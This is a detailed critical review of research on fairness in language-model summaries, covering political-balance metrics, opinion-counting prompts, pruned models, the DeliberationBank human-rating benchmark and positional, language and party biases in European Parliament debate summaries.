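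The two best models on Equal Fairness, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 72B, are the two worst on Ratio Fairness, the other political metric. Huang and colleagues attribute this conflict to an unavoidable trade-off between equal and proportional representation. But 75 of the 181 events have exactly three articles, one from each side, so the equal and proportional targets are the same for those events and a trade-off between them can't explain a conflict there.

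Treating the classifier's confidence as a share of the summary's content may be part of the explanation. A 95% confidence that a summary is centrist doesn't mean that 95% of its content comes from centrist publishers. If a summary drew equally on all three sides in a calm tone, the classifier might confidently label it centrist, and the summary's Ratio Fairness score would be about 0.67, worse than any model's average in the table. The two models with the worst Ratio Fairness also wrote the most neutral summaries, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

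The source and summary labels also measure different things. An article's label is based on its publisher, while a summary sentence's label is based on its wording. If a left-leaning newspaper quotes a Republican at length, the quotation counts as left in the source but may count as right in the summary. This could affect another of the paper's findings, that all thirteen models underrepresent the centre. On sources with equal numbers of left, centre and right articles, only 4% to 22% of the summary content had a centre label, compared with an expected 33%. The models may include more partisan material, or the classifier may seldom choose the centre label for this kind of text. Running the classifier on the source articles as well would help separate these explanations. Huang and colleagues give an F1 score of about 83% for the sentiment classifier but no accuracy figure for the political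 one, and they say that human validation would be useful.

The order of the articles made no significant difference in any of 195 tests, unlike the order of the tweets in DivSumm. The models are newer and the sources had only three to nine articles, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

Huang and colleagues tried four prompts meant to make the summaries fairer, ranging from a request to be unbiased to a list of each publisher's leaning. The three broader scores changed in different directions depending on the model, and the tone towards named people barely changed. Entity Coverage fell in all three model families, so the models left out more names when told to be balanced.

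### Two summaries of one story

Huang and colleagues illustrate their metrics with two summaries of the same news story, about Rudy Giuliani, the Mueller investigation and possible pardons by President Trump. They present the first as a case where the metrics detect bias and the second as an example of the metrics' limits.

| | Source | First summary | Second summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left / centre / right | 33 / 33 / 33% | 15 / 20 / 65% | 11 / 33 / 56% |
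| Equal Fairness gap | – | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Ratio Fairness distance | – | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Neutral sentences | 38% | 10% | 44% |
| Names kept | 74 in total | 8 | 13 |
| Change in tone towards one person | – | Mueller, from 5% to 67% negative | Giuliani, from 7% to 50% negative |

The first summary describes an "inflammatory attack" by Giuliani and a "controversial" investigation by Mueller. Giuliani had said he didn't understand the justification for jailing Paul Manafort, Trump's former campaign chairman, and the calmer second summary reports that he criticized the judge's decision. This counts as more neutral, but it also makes Giuliani's objection sound milder than it was.

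Huang and colleagues say that their metrics measure proportions, distances and coverage, so they can't capture choices such as "word selection or connotative framing". They call a balanced distribution "a necessary but not sufficient condition for comprehensive fairness". They recommend using the metrics to screen large numbers of summaries and having people check cases where the metrics are inconclusive.

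The limit exists, but the second summary is a poor example of it because the metrics flag that summary too. The high-street consultation provides a clearer example. A summary could say that a trader "pointed out" or "claimed" that deliveries would be harder. The stance, the argument and the number of sentences are the same, but "pointed out" presents the problem as a fact, while "claimed" makes it sound doubtful. PerspectiveSumm and Equal Coverage would probably also miss the difference, since the trader's comment supports both versions about equally.

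The first example summary, which the paper describes as severely imbalanced, has an Equal Fairness gap of 0.50, and eleven of the thirteen models have a larger gap on average. Either most of their summaries are at least as lopsided as that example, or the metric gives high scores to many summaries that are less lopsided. Chance accounts for some of the gap, because a fifteen-sentence summary with randomly assigned labels would have a gap of about 0.25 on average.

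In each example, the paper gives the same percentages for Equal Fairness and Ratio Fairness, although Equal Fairness should come from sentence labels and Ratio Fairness from confidence scores. The percentages for the second summary are multiples of one ninth, which is consistent with counting the labels of its nine sentences. The examples therefore don't show how Ratio Fairness behaves when calculated as defined.

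### REFER: asking models to count opinions first

Two studies from 2025 score the same summaries with both Second-Order SPD and PerspectiveSumm's BUR, UER and SOF, so they show whether sentence labels and estimated group shares lead to the same conclusions.

*REFER* tests whether a model writes fairer summaries if it first counts the opinions. The idea comes from the finding in psychology that people reason better about "four out of eight" than about "50%". The instruction asks the model to count, for example, the positive and negative texts, and then to write a balanced summary that reflects those numbers. The researchers added it to five existing approaches, including a plain request, a request to be fair and a request to think step by step. They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1 on 900 sets of eight Amazon reviews and 900 sets of 30 election tweets. In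 each collection, a third of the sets were balanced and the rest were split 75 to 25 in either direction.

The instruction to count helped most when the model also had to think step by step. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama on tweets, the absolute SPD score fell from 0.38 to 0.33, UER from 8.9% to 8.4% and SOF from 8.7% to 8.1%. The caption of the results table reverses the signs, but the detailed results match this reading. The 8-billion-parameter Llama often did worse with the instruction, and in the published example it skipped the counting.

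On the tweets, BUR, the percentage of unfair summaries, stayed between 64.6% and 67.1% for every model and prompt, probably because two-thirds of the sources were uneven. A scorer that assigned half of every summary to each side would rate all summaries of balanced sources as fair and all summaries of uneven sources as unfair. This would give a BUR of 66.7% and a UER of about 8.3%, close to the reported UER values of 8.4% to 8.9%.

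The SOF scores follow the same pattern. They are about 0.01 on balanced tweets and 0.12 to 0.13 on uneven ones, where a constant even split would give 0 and 0.125. The share-based metrics therefore mostly measured how the researchers had composed the test set. The same problem seemed possible in PerspectiveSumm's results on the Claritin tweets, and the numbers here fit it closely. BARTScore, the scorer used for all three metrics, apparently rated the summaries about equally close to both sides' tweets, whatever the models wrote.

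Second-Order SPD doesn't depend on that scorer. In about a third of the comparisons across both datasets, SPD and UER moved in opposite directions when the researchers added the counting instruction. For GPT-4o mini with the plain request on tweets, SPD improved from 0.33 to 0.30 while UER worsened from 8.6% to 8.8%. For GPT-3.5 Turbo with the instruction to act as an unbiased person, SPD worsened and UER improved.

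When a model counts the reviews, it can also produce a summary that neither kind of metric handles well. The larger Llama began one summary by saying that four of the eight reviews were positive and four negative, when the correct counts were six and two. A correct sentence would have told the reader the exact balance. But the classifier would have counted it as an even split, because splitting would turn it into one positive statement, "six reviews are positive", and one negative statement, "two reviews are negative".

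### Pruned models

In *Less Is More?*, Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025) found similar conflicts when they studied pruning, which removes some of a model's weights so that it takes fewer resources to run. They pruned TinyLlama, Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B with several methods and compared the pruned models' summaries with those of the full models. Most methods use a small set of example texts to decide which weights to remove, so the researchers also varied the political leaning or sentiment of those examples.

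Removing more weights generally made the summaries less fair, even when their quality did not drop. The choice of pruning method mattered more than the choice of examples. Huang and colleagues also propose their own pruning method, HGLA, which removes weights that contribute little when the model reads the example texts but strongly affect what it writes.

The table shows the change in each metric after HGLA removed 40% of the weights, using only right-leaning tweets as examples. Positive numbers mean fairer summaries.

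| Model | SPD | BUR | UER | SOF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | +0.170 | +0.100 | +0.015 | +0.003 |
| Gemma 2B | +0.112 | +0.047 | +0.004 | +0.015 |
| TinyLlama | −0.258 | +0.067 | +0.011 | +0.010 |

On all four metrics, the first two models became fairer. TinyLlama became fairer on the three share-based metrics (BUR, UER and SOF) but much less fair on SPD. Their agreement is weak evidence against SPD, because all three use the same estimated shares and any error in those shares affects them all.

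Human judgments could settle such a conflict, but the study's annotators compared other summaries. These were 100 pairs of review summaries written by TinyLlama with 30% of its weights removed and only negative reviews as examples. The researchers chose this setting because the metrics had shown an improvement there. For each pair, annotators listed the positive and negative opinions in the source and picked the summary that better preserved their distribution. The researchers converted these choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. HGLA came first with 1,451 points, followed by SparseGPT with 1,420, and the lowest-rated method had 1,350. HGLA's 31-point lead corresponds to winning about 54% of direct comparisons, too small a margin to establish a winner from 100 pairs. The annotators didn't compare HGLA with the unpruned model, so their ratings also can't confirm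 that pruning made any summary fairer.

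## DeliberationBank: asking participants whether a summary represents them

The scorers and classifiers described so far estimate from text alone whether a summary represents people. Researchers can also ask the people themselves, and count a summary as representative if those whose opinions were summarized agree that it reflects their views. Chhikara and colleagues did this with 30 authors. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (October 2025, revised February 2026) collected opinions from 3,000 people, had 4,500 others judge summaries, and trained a model to predict those judgments.

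Asking participants avoids several problems with automatic scorers. The opponent who wrote to the council about disabled access knows what she meant, so she can recognize her point in a paraphrase that shares no words with her comment, and she can tell when a sentence on the same subject misses it. Nobody has to assign her to a group first.

### Who wrote the opinions and who judged the summaries

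The DeliberationBank dataset covers ten questions. Five, such as whether the government should provide basic health insurance for everyone, have two opposing answers. The other five are open-ended, such as how AI has changed the respondent's life. For each question, the researchers recruited 300 people in the United States through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies.

Five models (GPT-5, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-32B) then summarized sets of 10, 20, 30 or more of these opinions, three times for each set size, producing 750 summaries. The prompt contained instructions to write an overall summary and give any statistics as percentages, but did not mention fairness.

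A separate group of 4,500 people judged the summaries, six people to each. Every judge first wrote an opinion on the question and then rated one summary from 1 to 5 on four points:

- **Representativeness:** how far the summary reflects the judge's own perspective.
- **Informativeness:** how much useful information it provides.
- **Neutrality:** whether it presents a balanced and unbiased view of the issue.
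- **Policy approval:** whether the judge would approve of policymakers using it to make decisions.

The judges then compared the summary with another one on the same question, again on all four points.

The judges were not among the 3,000 people who supplied the source comments, so a low rating can reflect a gap in the source as well as an omission by the summarizer. Suppose a resident who missed the council's consultation worries that the closure would delay ambulances, which none of the eight comments mentioned. She should answer that a summary of those comments doesn't reflect her view, even if it represents all eight commenters. This will happen most often to people with unusual opinions, especially when the source has only ten comments.

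### What a participant's rating measures

A rating also depends on more than coverage. Suppose a summary reports that most residents want the closure because the street would be safer, and that some object because disabled visitors would lose access. An opponent might give it a 5 because it includes her argument, or a 2 because its overall message favors the closure. Either rating would be a reasonable answer to whether the summary reflects her perspective. A polite or confident tone could raise the rating even if the content stayed the same.

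The judges saw a summary but not its source, so they could tell whether it included their own view but not whether it left out someone else's. They also couldn't check the percentages. If a summary reported that 60% of residents supported the closure when the true figure was 75%, every resident might still find their own argument in it and rate it highly. When judging neutrality, they could notice loaded wording, but if a summary gave both sides equal weight, they couldn't tell whether the public was really that divided.

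### How DeliberationJudge predicts a rating

Large evaluations need far more ratings than people can supply, so the researchers trained a model, DeliberationJudge, to predict them. It is based on DeBERTa, a small language model that reads text but doesn't generate it. It takes the question, one person's opinion and a summary, and outputs four scores between 0 and 1, one for each point the judges rated. The researchers randomly split the 4,500 sets of judgments into 3,600 for training and 900 for testing.

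They trained the model on ratings and comparisons together. Ratings kept their values from 1 to 5, while the researchers stretched the comparisons to run from −1 to 7. They then converted both to a scale from 0 to 1:

y = (r + 1) / 8

Here r is the rating or stretched comparison. A rating of 1 becomes 0.25, a 3 becomes 0.5 and a 5 becomes 0.75. A score of 0.6 corresponds to a rating of about 3.8 out of 5, and a difference of 0.1 corresponds to 0.8 rating points. These conversions are approximate because the model was also trained on the comparisons.

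Mixing the two kinds of answer creates a problem when a judge finds two summaries equally good. The stretched comparison is then 3, even if both summaries were excellent and would each have been rated 5. Adding a preference between −2 and 2 to a rating would avoid this problem and give the same range, from −1 to 7, but the researchers describe a direct linear conversion.

Training used the Huber loss, which squares small errors but lets errors above a threshold grow only in proportion to their size. This normally limits the influence of erratic ratings. Here, however, the threshold was 1, and predicted and actual ratings both lay between 0 and 1, so no error could exceed it. The training therefore used ordinary squared error, with no extra protection against erratic ratings.

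### Agreement with human judges

The table gives rank correlations between automatic and human judgments, where 1 means perfect agreement on the order and 0 means no agreement. The prompts for the general models GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet included five example judgments. GPT-4.1 was further trained on the same human judgments used to train DeliberationJudge.

| Automatic judge | Questions | Representativeness | Informativeness | Neutrality | Policy approval |
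|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeliberationJudge | Original ten | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5, five examples | Original ten | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, five examples | Original ten | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4.1, trained | Original ten | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| DeliberationJudge | Two new ones | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4.1, trained | Two new ones | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

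DeliberationJudge's reported overall correlation is about 0.48, compared with 0.20 for the next-best model. Its lead is much smaller on representativeness, where GPT-5 reaches 0.37 with five examples and the better general models reach 0.30 to 0.35 without any. Most of DeliberationJudge's advantage comes from informativeness and neutrality.

Some of that advantage may come from the way the researchers split the judgments, which was at random between the training and test sets. Six people judged each summary, so nearly every summary in the test set also has judgments in the training set. DeliberationJudge could have learned which summaries people liked, or which questions drew high ratings, without comparing each summary with the participant's opinion. The general models had at most five examples to learn from.

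The two new questions, on banning mobile phones in schools and on flexible working, remove this advantage. The researchers recruited 100 new authors and 100 new judges for each. DeliberationJudge's correlation fell to 0.20 on representativeness and to nearly zero on informativeness. With 200 judges, the sampling error is roughly ±0.14, so the true values could be somewhat higher or close to zero.

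The council's high street consultation would also be a new question for DeliberationJudge. The general models had a higher correlation on the original ten questions than DeliberationJudge had on the two new ones. Because the questions differ, this doesn't prove that a general model would do better on the consultation, but the results give the council no reason to expect DeliberationJudge to do better.

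The choice of base model is another reason for caution. The larger version of DeBERTa, trained on the same data, reached only 0.16 on representativeness, compared with 0.47 for the smaller one. The researchers conclude that the smaller version best balances capacity and generalization. Such a large drop could also mean that training failed for the larger model, or that the good result depends on details that may not carry over to another dataset.

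The highest achievable correlation is also unknown. Two people with the same opinion might rate the same summary differently, and no automatic judge could predict both ratings. We can't tell from DeliberationBank how often this happens, because only one person rated each combination of opinion and summary. A correlation of 0.47 may therefore be closer to the achievable maximum than to 1.

Averaging many judgments cancels out some individual errors, so they matter less in a ranking of models. The researchers compared human and automatic rankings of the five models that wrote the original summaries. The rank correlation was 1.00 for informativeness and 0.90 for both neutrality and policy approval, but only 0.60 for representativeness. With five models, a random ranking would reach 0.60 or more about one time in six.

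### Scores for eighteen models

The main benchmark in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* covers eighteen models. For each question, every model summarized eleven sets of 10 to 300 opinions, three times per set. DeliberationJudge scored each summary against every opinion it was based on, so the opinions now came from people whose views the models had summarized.

This required nearly 700,000 judgments. DeliberationJudge takes about 0.03 seconds per judgment, or under six hours in total. Most of the general models take more than eight seconds, or about two months in total if they ran one judgment at a time.

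The overall score is the average of the four predicted ratings. The right-hand column converts it back to the five-point scale.

| Overall score | Models | Approximate rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60–0.63 | GPT-5 Mini (0.622), GPT-5 (0.617), Claude Sonnet 4 (0.615), Claude Opus 4 (0.614), Qwen3-32B (0.609), Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.605) | 3.8–4.0 |
| 0.58–0.60 | Grok 4 (0.594), Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.594), Qwen3-235B (0.593), Qwen3-14B (0.584), Qwen3-1.7B (0.583), DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning (0.580) | 3.6–3.8 |
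| 0.55–0.58 | DeepSeek-V3.1 without reasoning (0.576), Qwen3-4B (0.575), Qwen3-8B (0.575), GPT-4o Mini (0.571), Qwen3-30B (0.571), Qwen3-0.6B (0.550) | 3.4–3.6 |

The best and worst models are about 0.6 rating points apart, although one is a commercial model from 2025 and the other is small enough to run on a phone. Larger Qwen models usually did better, but the 1.7-billion-parameter version beat the 4- and 8-billion versions, and the 32-billion version beat the 235-billion one.

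The reported margins of error are only 0.003 to 0.006, but they reflect variation between repeated summaries, not errors by DeliberationJudge. If its human judges liked GPT-5's style, DeliberationJudge may have learned to reward that style. Repeating the summaries wouldn't reveal this, or whether other readers share that preference. All the judges were in the United States and had signed up for paid studies.

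The overall score is also a weak measure of representation, which makes up only a quarter of it. Most of Qwen3-32B's 0.015 lead over Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro must come from the three ratings other than neutrality, although DeliberationBank attributes the lead mainly to neutrality. Neutrality scores differed by only about 0.02 across all the models, which can account for at most 0.005 of the overall score.

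### The deficit for minority opinions

To find out whether summaries serve people with minority opinions less well, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions: whether the Trump administration's tariffs would help or harm the country, and how AI had changed the respondent's life. Participants also said whether they thought their opinion differed from that of most people in the United States. The researchers counted those who answered yes as the minority and compared them with those who answered no or weren't sure.

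The models then summarized all 1,000 opinions at once, and DeliberationJudge predicted how representative each author would find the result. Every model's summaries scored lower on average for people with minority opinions. The difference was up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI, or roughly 0.6 and 0.2 rating points. The researchers suggest that the gap is larger on tariffs because fewer people held minority opinions on that topic, which made those opinions easier for the models to miss.

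This definition of a minority depends on what participants believe other Americans think, not on the opinions in the source. A participant who opposes the tariffs but thinks most Americans support them belongs to the minority, even if most of the other 999 participants also oppose them. The gap therefore doesn't directly measure how a model treats opinions that are rare in its source.

Agreement could also explain why the gap was larger on tariffs. People who hold a minority view on tariffs will often read a summary whose main message contradicts that view. If the original judges gave lower ratings to summaries they disagreed with, DeliberationJudge would have learned to do the same. The question about AI has no opposing sides, so disagreement should matter less there.

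The researchers used a different method to extend the analysis to all ten questions. They turned the 300 opinions on each question into embeddings and treated those far from the rest as minority opinions. The minority opinions scored 0.036 lower on average, or about 0.3 rating points. As a control, the researchers drew random groups of the same size, whose average gap was 0.001.

The researchers stress that the minority gap is 34 times the random one. That ratio has little meaning, because the expected gap for random groups is zero, and dividing any real difference by a number close to zero gives a huge result. The control shows that the gap isn't due to chance, but not that the summarizers caused it. An embedding can be an outlier because the opinion is rare, but also because the text is off-topic, very short or unusually worded. Such a text tends to match any summary poorly, even one that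 reports its point.

The gap also hardly varied between models, ranging from 0.031 to 0.040. The researchers take this as evidence of a universal problem with language models. But GPT-5 and a model with 0.6 billion parameters have almost the same gap, so much of it may come from the opinions or from DeliberationJudge. DeliberationJudge was trained on ratings from people whose own opinions were not among those summarized. Raters with unusual opinions often had no one like them among the people summarized, and would have been right to give low ratings. DeliberationJudge could have learned to give unusual opinions low scores, and then done so even when the summary included them.

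Two simple experiments could separate these explanations. Researchers could add a sentence to each summary that clearly states the minority's argument, then check whether the minority's scores rise. They could also pair each opinion with a summary of opinions on a different question. If minority opinions still scored lower than the others, the gap could not come from what the summary left out.

### Input order and input size

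An earlier abstract on Stanford University's page for *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* lists sensitivity to input order among the risks of using language models for this task. The revised abstract omits this risk, but the introduction still lists order bias among the study's findings.

The experiment in the revised version found no such bias. GPT-5 Mini and Qwen3-30B summarized the first 500 and then all 1,000 of the opinions on tariffs and AI. The researchers averaged the representativeness scores over successive blocks of twenty opinions and saw no steady rise or fall across the list. This rules out a strong preference for early or late comments in these two models. A moderate preference for both ends over the middle would be harder to spot because it wouldn't produce a steady rise or fall. Olabisi and Agrawal did find order effects on tweets, but they had placed all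 of one group's tweets first.

The number of opinions had a clearer effect. Average scores rose as the source grew from 10 to about 100 opinions and then levelled off. The researchers conclude that the models fail to make use of larger sets. But once 100 people have answered a question, most new answers probably repeat earlier arguments, so a summary that already contains those arguments has little room to improve.

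The rise is harder to explain, because a summary should be able to represent ten opinions more completely than a hundred. But the score includes informativeness as well as representativeness, and a summary of 100 opinions has more to report. DeliberationJudge may also favour broad summaries because its human judges, whose own opinions were not among those summarised, were more likely to find their views in a broad summary.

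Scores also varied by subject. They were above average for the questions on tipping and on real names in social media, where opinions were more concentrated, and lower for the question on internet influencers, where opinions were more scattered. Eleven of the eighteen models scored higher on the two-sided questions than on the open-ended ones, but this is too close to an even split to establish a general difference.

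### From individual ratings to space for a minority

Even perfectly accurate ratings would not determine how much of a summary a small group should get. Suppose six supporters of the closure rate a summary 5 for representativeness and the two opponents rate it 1. The average is 4. A second summary that all eight people rate 4 has the same average, although only the first represents the opponents poorly.

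In a large consultation, the average rating can barely change when a summary omits a whole group's views. If a summary drops the views of 5% of participants and their ratings fall from 5 to 1, the average falls by 0.2 points, or 0.025 on DeliberationJudge's scale. If the other three ratings stay the same, the overall benchmark score falls by 0.006, which is about the size of the reported margins of error. A developer who chose a model by its overall score could easily miss the omission.

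Reporting the gap between groups, as the researchers do for minority opinions, makes such a loss visible. A gap of zero would mean that the groups feel equally well represented on average, much as Equal Coverage requires equal coverage for every group. But it wouldn't tell us how many sentences each group should get. One opponent might be satisfied with a single clause about disabled access, while another might want half the summary. Proportional and equal representation both set a target for space, whereas ratings measure satisfaction, and people who expect little may be satisfied with very little. The gap can also be zero if everyone is equally dissatisfied.

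Social choice theory, which studies how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision, offers a rule that does set a minimum, called justified representation. When k candidates are chosen to represent n people, any group of at least n/k people who all approve of the same candidate must include someone who approves of a chosen candidate. With eight residents and a four-sentence summary, a group needs at least two members. If both opponents would approve of a sentence such as "The closure would make access harder", the summary must include a sentence that at least one of them approves of.

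The rule gives no guarantee to smaller groups. With 80 residents and four sentences, a point made by 19 people could go unmentioned. To apply the rule, the council would also need to know which sentences each resident approves of, including sentences left out of the summary, but DeliberationBank has ratings only for whole summaries.

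## European Parliament debates: measuring which speakers are left out

A parliamentary record names everyone who speaks, so evaluators can check how well a summary represents each person without first sorting people into groups. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) did this for the European Parliament in *Identifying Algorithmic and Domain-Specific Bias in Parliamentary Debate Summarisation*. They measured how much of each speech a reader could recover from a summary of the debate, then tested whether that amount depended on when the person spoke, the language they used or their party.

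The first version of the study, posted in July 2025, covers four models and 93 translated debates, with 2,976 speeches by 719 speakers from nine party groups. A revised version covers five models, including Claude, GPT-5, Phi-4 and Gemma 3, and adds the comparison between languages. The regression figures below come from the first version.

### Reconstructing each speech from the summary

The procedure has four steps:

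1. A model condenses each speech into a form with fixed headings: headline, issue, position, argument, proposal and two or three quotes.
2. The same model writes a summary of the whole debate from these forms.
3. A different model, Qwen3, receives only the debate summary and a speaker's name, and tries to fill in that speaker's form again.
4. BERTScore compares the reconstructed form, ŝ, with the original form, s.

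BERTScore matches each token in one text with the most similar token in the other:

P = (1/|ŝ|) Σ_{u in ŝ} max_{v in s} cos(u, v)

R = (1/|s|) Σ_{v in s} max_{u in ŝ} cos(u, v)

fidelity = F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Precision (P) falls if the summary attributes things to speakers that they didn't say, and recall (R) falls if it omits things they said. A speaker the summary never mentions gets a fidelity of 0.

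This procedure penalizes misattribution, which Equal Coverage does not. Suppose a resident raises disabled access at a public council meeting about the high street, and the summary credits her point to another resident. Equal Coverage would still count her as covered because her comment supports the claim, but in this procedure Qwen3 would find nothing under her name.

The standard is also stricter than most of the earlier ones. It applies equal representation to individuals, so a summary must reflect every speaker's views with equal fidelity. If ten members make the same argument and the summary attributes it only to "many speakers", each of the ten counts as poorly represented. A summary of 70 speeches could therefore score poorly and still be a good guide to the arguments.

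The score depends on Qwen3 finding what the summary contains. To check this, Cunningham and colleagues had four models reconstruct the same 147 speeches from seven summaries. The lowest correlation between any two models' scores was 0.74. Some of that agreement is easy to reach, since every model should give a score near 0 to a speaker who isn't in the summary. Cunningham and colleagues also compared Qwen3's reconstructions with the debate summaries and found an average precision of 0.80. They conclude that low fidelity mostly comes from the summaries. But precision only detects material that Qwen3 added, so Qwen3 could still have missed material in the summaries.

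Both checks compare models with models. For the revised version, Cunningham and colleagues also published a task for human annotators to check the extracted positions. This can test whether the extraction works, but not whether a higher BERTScore means that a speaker would feel better represented. "She supports the closure because of safety" and "She opposes the closure because of safety" share nearly all their words, so BERTScore may give them a high similarity score.

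### Speakers in the middle

The researchers fitted a curve to the fidelity scores for each model:

logit(μ) = β₀ + β₁x + β₂x²

Here μ is the expected fidelity and x is the speaker's place in the debate, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. The logit keeps predictions between 0 and 1, and the squared term lets the curve dip in the middle. Further terms give each summarization method its own curve. The values below are calculated from the published coefficients. "Flat" means the model received all the forms at once, in speaking order.

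| Model | Flat: first | Flat: middle | Flat: last | Hierarchical: first | Hierarchical: middle | Hierarchical: last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Phi-4 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

With flat summarization, Claude's summaries favoured early speakers, while those from Mistral and Phi-4 favoured the last speakers and left out many in the middle entirely. The revised study concludes that flat summaries from all five models have a positional bias against the middle, but GPT-4.1's fidelity declined through the debate rather than dipping in the middle, and GPT-5 shows no significant U-shape in the revised version.

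Speeches in the middle might also be less important, or repeat what others have said, in which case a sensible summary would give them less space. An experiment can separate these explanations from the effect of position by moving the same text around. Ravaut, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *On Context Utilization in Summarization with Large Language Models*, placed one relevant document among four or six unrelated ones and asked models to summarize only that document. Summary quality dropped noticeably when the relevant document was neither first nor last. The models they tested are now old, but the result shows that position alone can make a summary worse. Olabisi and Agrawal's results with reordered tweets also suggest that position matters.

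### How hierarchical summarization works

In hierarchical summarization, the model first writes four separate summaries, covering the issues, positions, arguments and proposals from all the forms. It then writes the final summary from these four. In the high-street meeting, one of the four would cover what residents want the council to do, and another would cover their reasons.

This probably helps because each call handles less text, and a speaker the model overlooks among the positions can still appear among the arguments. The last call also no longer includes the long sequence of speeches. Sorting alone seems to help less, since the effect on speaker order was similar but weaker when the researchers kept the same headings and skipped the intermediate summaries.

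A hierarchy without that structure may not help. Ravaut and colleagues cut long texts into blocks of 1,500 words, summarized each block, and then summarized the summaries. This method worked well on scientific papers but seemed to harm summaries in other domains, perhaps because papers are divided into clear sections. Even in the parliamentary study, a version with only one level of hierarchy made the order effect worse for Phi-4 and Gemma 3.

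A flatter curve also doesn't always help middle speakers. Claude's hierarchical summaries were more even because early speakers lost fidelity, while middle speakers gained none, and its average fell slightly, from 0.239 to 0.230. GPT-4.1 improved for speakers in the middle and at the end. Mistral and Phi-4 represented middle speakers more faithfully but the last speakers less so, and their plain averages rose from 0.072 to 0.142 and from 0.096 to 0.132. The fitted curves overstate these two models' averages for flat summaries, so the losses at the end may be smaller than the table indicates.

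For GPT-4.1, adding one instruction to give equal attention to all speakers worked about as well as the hierarchical method. By the same calculation, the instruction raised the score for middle speakers from 0.20 to 0.29, compared with 0.27 for the hierarchical method. The summaries produced with the instruction were also longer, which leaves more room for every speaker. The instruction had no effect on average fidelity for the two small models.

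### The language penalty in originals and translations

In the revised study, all five models represent speakers of lower-resource languages (those with relatively little text available for training models) less faithfully. This gap remains under every summarization method, although speaking order has a larger effect than language.

Hierarchical summarization can reduce a position effect because it changes where a speaker's content appears in the input, but it doesn't change the content itself. A vague or incomplete form is still vague or incomplete after the model sorts its parts under four headings.

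Cunningham and colleagues ran the comparison twice, once with the multilingual transcripts and once with the Parliament's official translations, and the penalty appeared both times. They attribute it to training data and disparities in language resources. Shah, Chandak and Suri (2023), in *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Models*, found that none of the three multilingual models they examined represented low-resource languages as well as high-resource ones. But when a model reads an English translation of a Maltese speech, its poor Maltese can't cause the loss, so the penalty is hard to explain simply by models understanding these languages less well.

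The translations also weaken a second explanation, that the scorer causes the penalty. Several studies have found that multilingual embeddings can depend on the language of a text as well as its meaning:

- *LAReQA*, a benchmark for finding answers in a multilingual pool, reports that all its baseline models (*LAReQA*, 2020) favoured answers in the language of the question to some degree.
- *Making Monolingual Sentence Embeddings Multilingual using Knowledge Distillation* (2020) found a similar bias in two widely used embedding models, LASER and LaBSE, but hardly any in two others.
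- *Overview of BioASQ 2025* (2025), a report on a biomedical competition, warns that its BERTScore results for languages other than English suffer because the scorer uses a multilingual model.

A scorer with this bias would give an English reconstruction of a Maltese speech a lower mark than an equally good reconstruction of an English speech. This can't happen if the scorer compares two English texts.

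The comparison doesn't rule out other explanations. A translation can lose detail or read awkwardly, and either could make a speech easier to omit or harder to match. Speakers of smaller languages may talk more often about national matters that a summary of a European debate leaves out. Qwen3 also looks for each person by name, so if a model drops or misspells unfamiliar names, the speakers with those names would score lower in both runs.

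The penalty could come from poor comprehension in the run with original transcripts and from awkward translation in the other. Its size therefore also matters, because a much smaller penalty with translations would mean that comprehension still accounts for part of the original one. A better test would compare speeches by members who sometimes speak in English and sometimes in their first language, because the name, party and nationality stay the same.

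### Separating speaking order from language and party

Suppose one party's members usually open debates and another's usually speak in the middle. With Claude's flat summaries, the first party would have an average fidelity of about 0.33 and the second about 0.21, even if Claude paid no attention to party. The same could happen with languages. The regression for party therefore includes speaking order and its square, so that it compares members at the same point in a debate:

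logit(μ) = β₀ + β₁x + β₂x² + Σ_g β_g · Party_g

Party_g is 1 for members of group g and 0 for everyone else. The largest group, the European People's Party, serves as the baseline.

Speaking order can also hide a real difference between parties. If a model omits nearly everyone who speaks in the middle of a debate, those speakers score close to 0 whatever their party, and no adjustment can reveal whom the model would have favoured. This happened with the small models, whose party differences became measurable only under hierarchical summarization.

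The published formula doesn't account for up to 70 speeches sharing one summary, or for each member giving about four speeches on average. Scores within a debate are probably correlated, so the reported confidence intervals may be too narrow.

*Assessing the Political Fairness of Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found that multilingual language models translated European Parliament speeches by the majority parties of left and right better than those by outsider parties. Official translations may not share this pattern, but differences between parties measured on translated speeches could partly reflect differences in translation quality.

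### More complete coverage of the left

Most of the models summarize left-of-centre speakers more completely than other speakers. In the paper's first version, the differences were widest in Claude's summaries, which were most faithful to The Left and notably less faithful to Identity and Democracy, a right-wing group. In the revised version, recall is higher for left-of-centre parties, especially in Claude's summaries, which means the summaries include more of what those parties' members said.

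Cunningham and colleagues interpret low recall as inclusion bias and low precision as hallucination bias, terms that Steen and Markert (2023) had defined for demographic groups in *Bias in News Summarization*. The researchers give an omitted speaker a precision of 1, so omitting speakers can raise a party's average precision. If a summary includes all of one party's speakers with a precision of 0.6, that party averages 0.6. If it omits half of another party's speakers and includes the rest with a precision of 0.6, that party averages 0.8. The second party appears to be reported more accurately, so a lower precision for the left would not by itself show that models hallucinate more about it.

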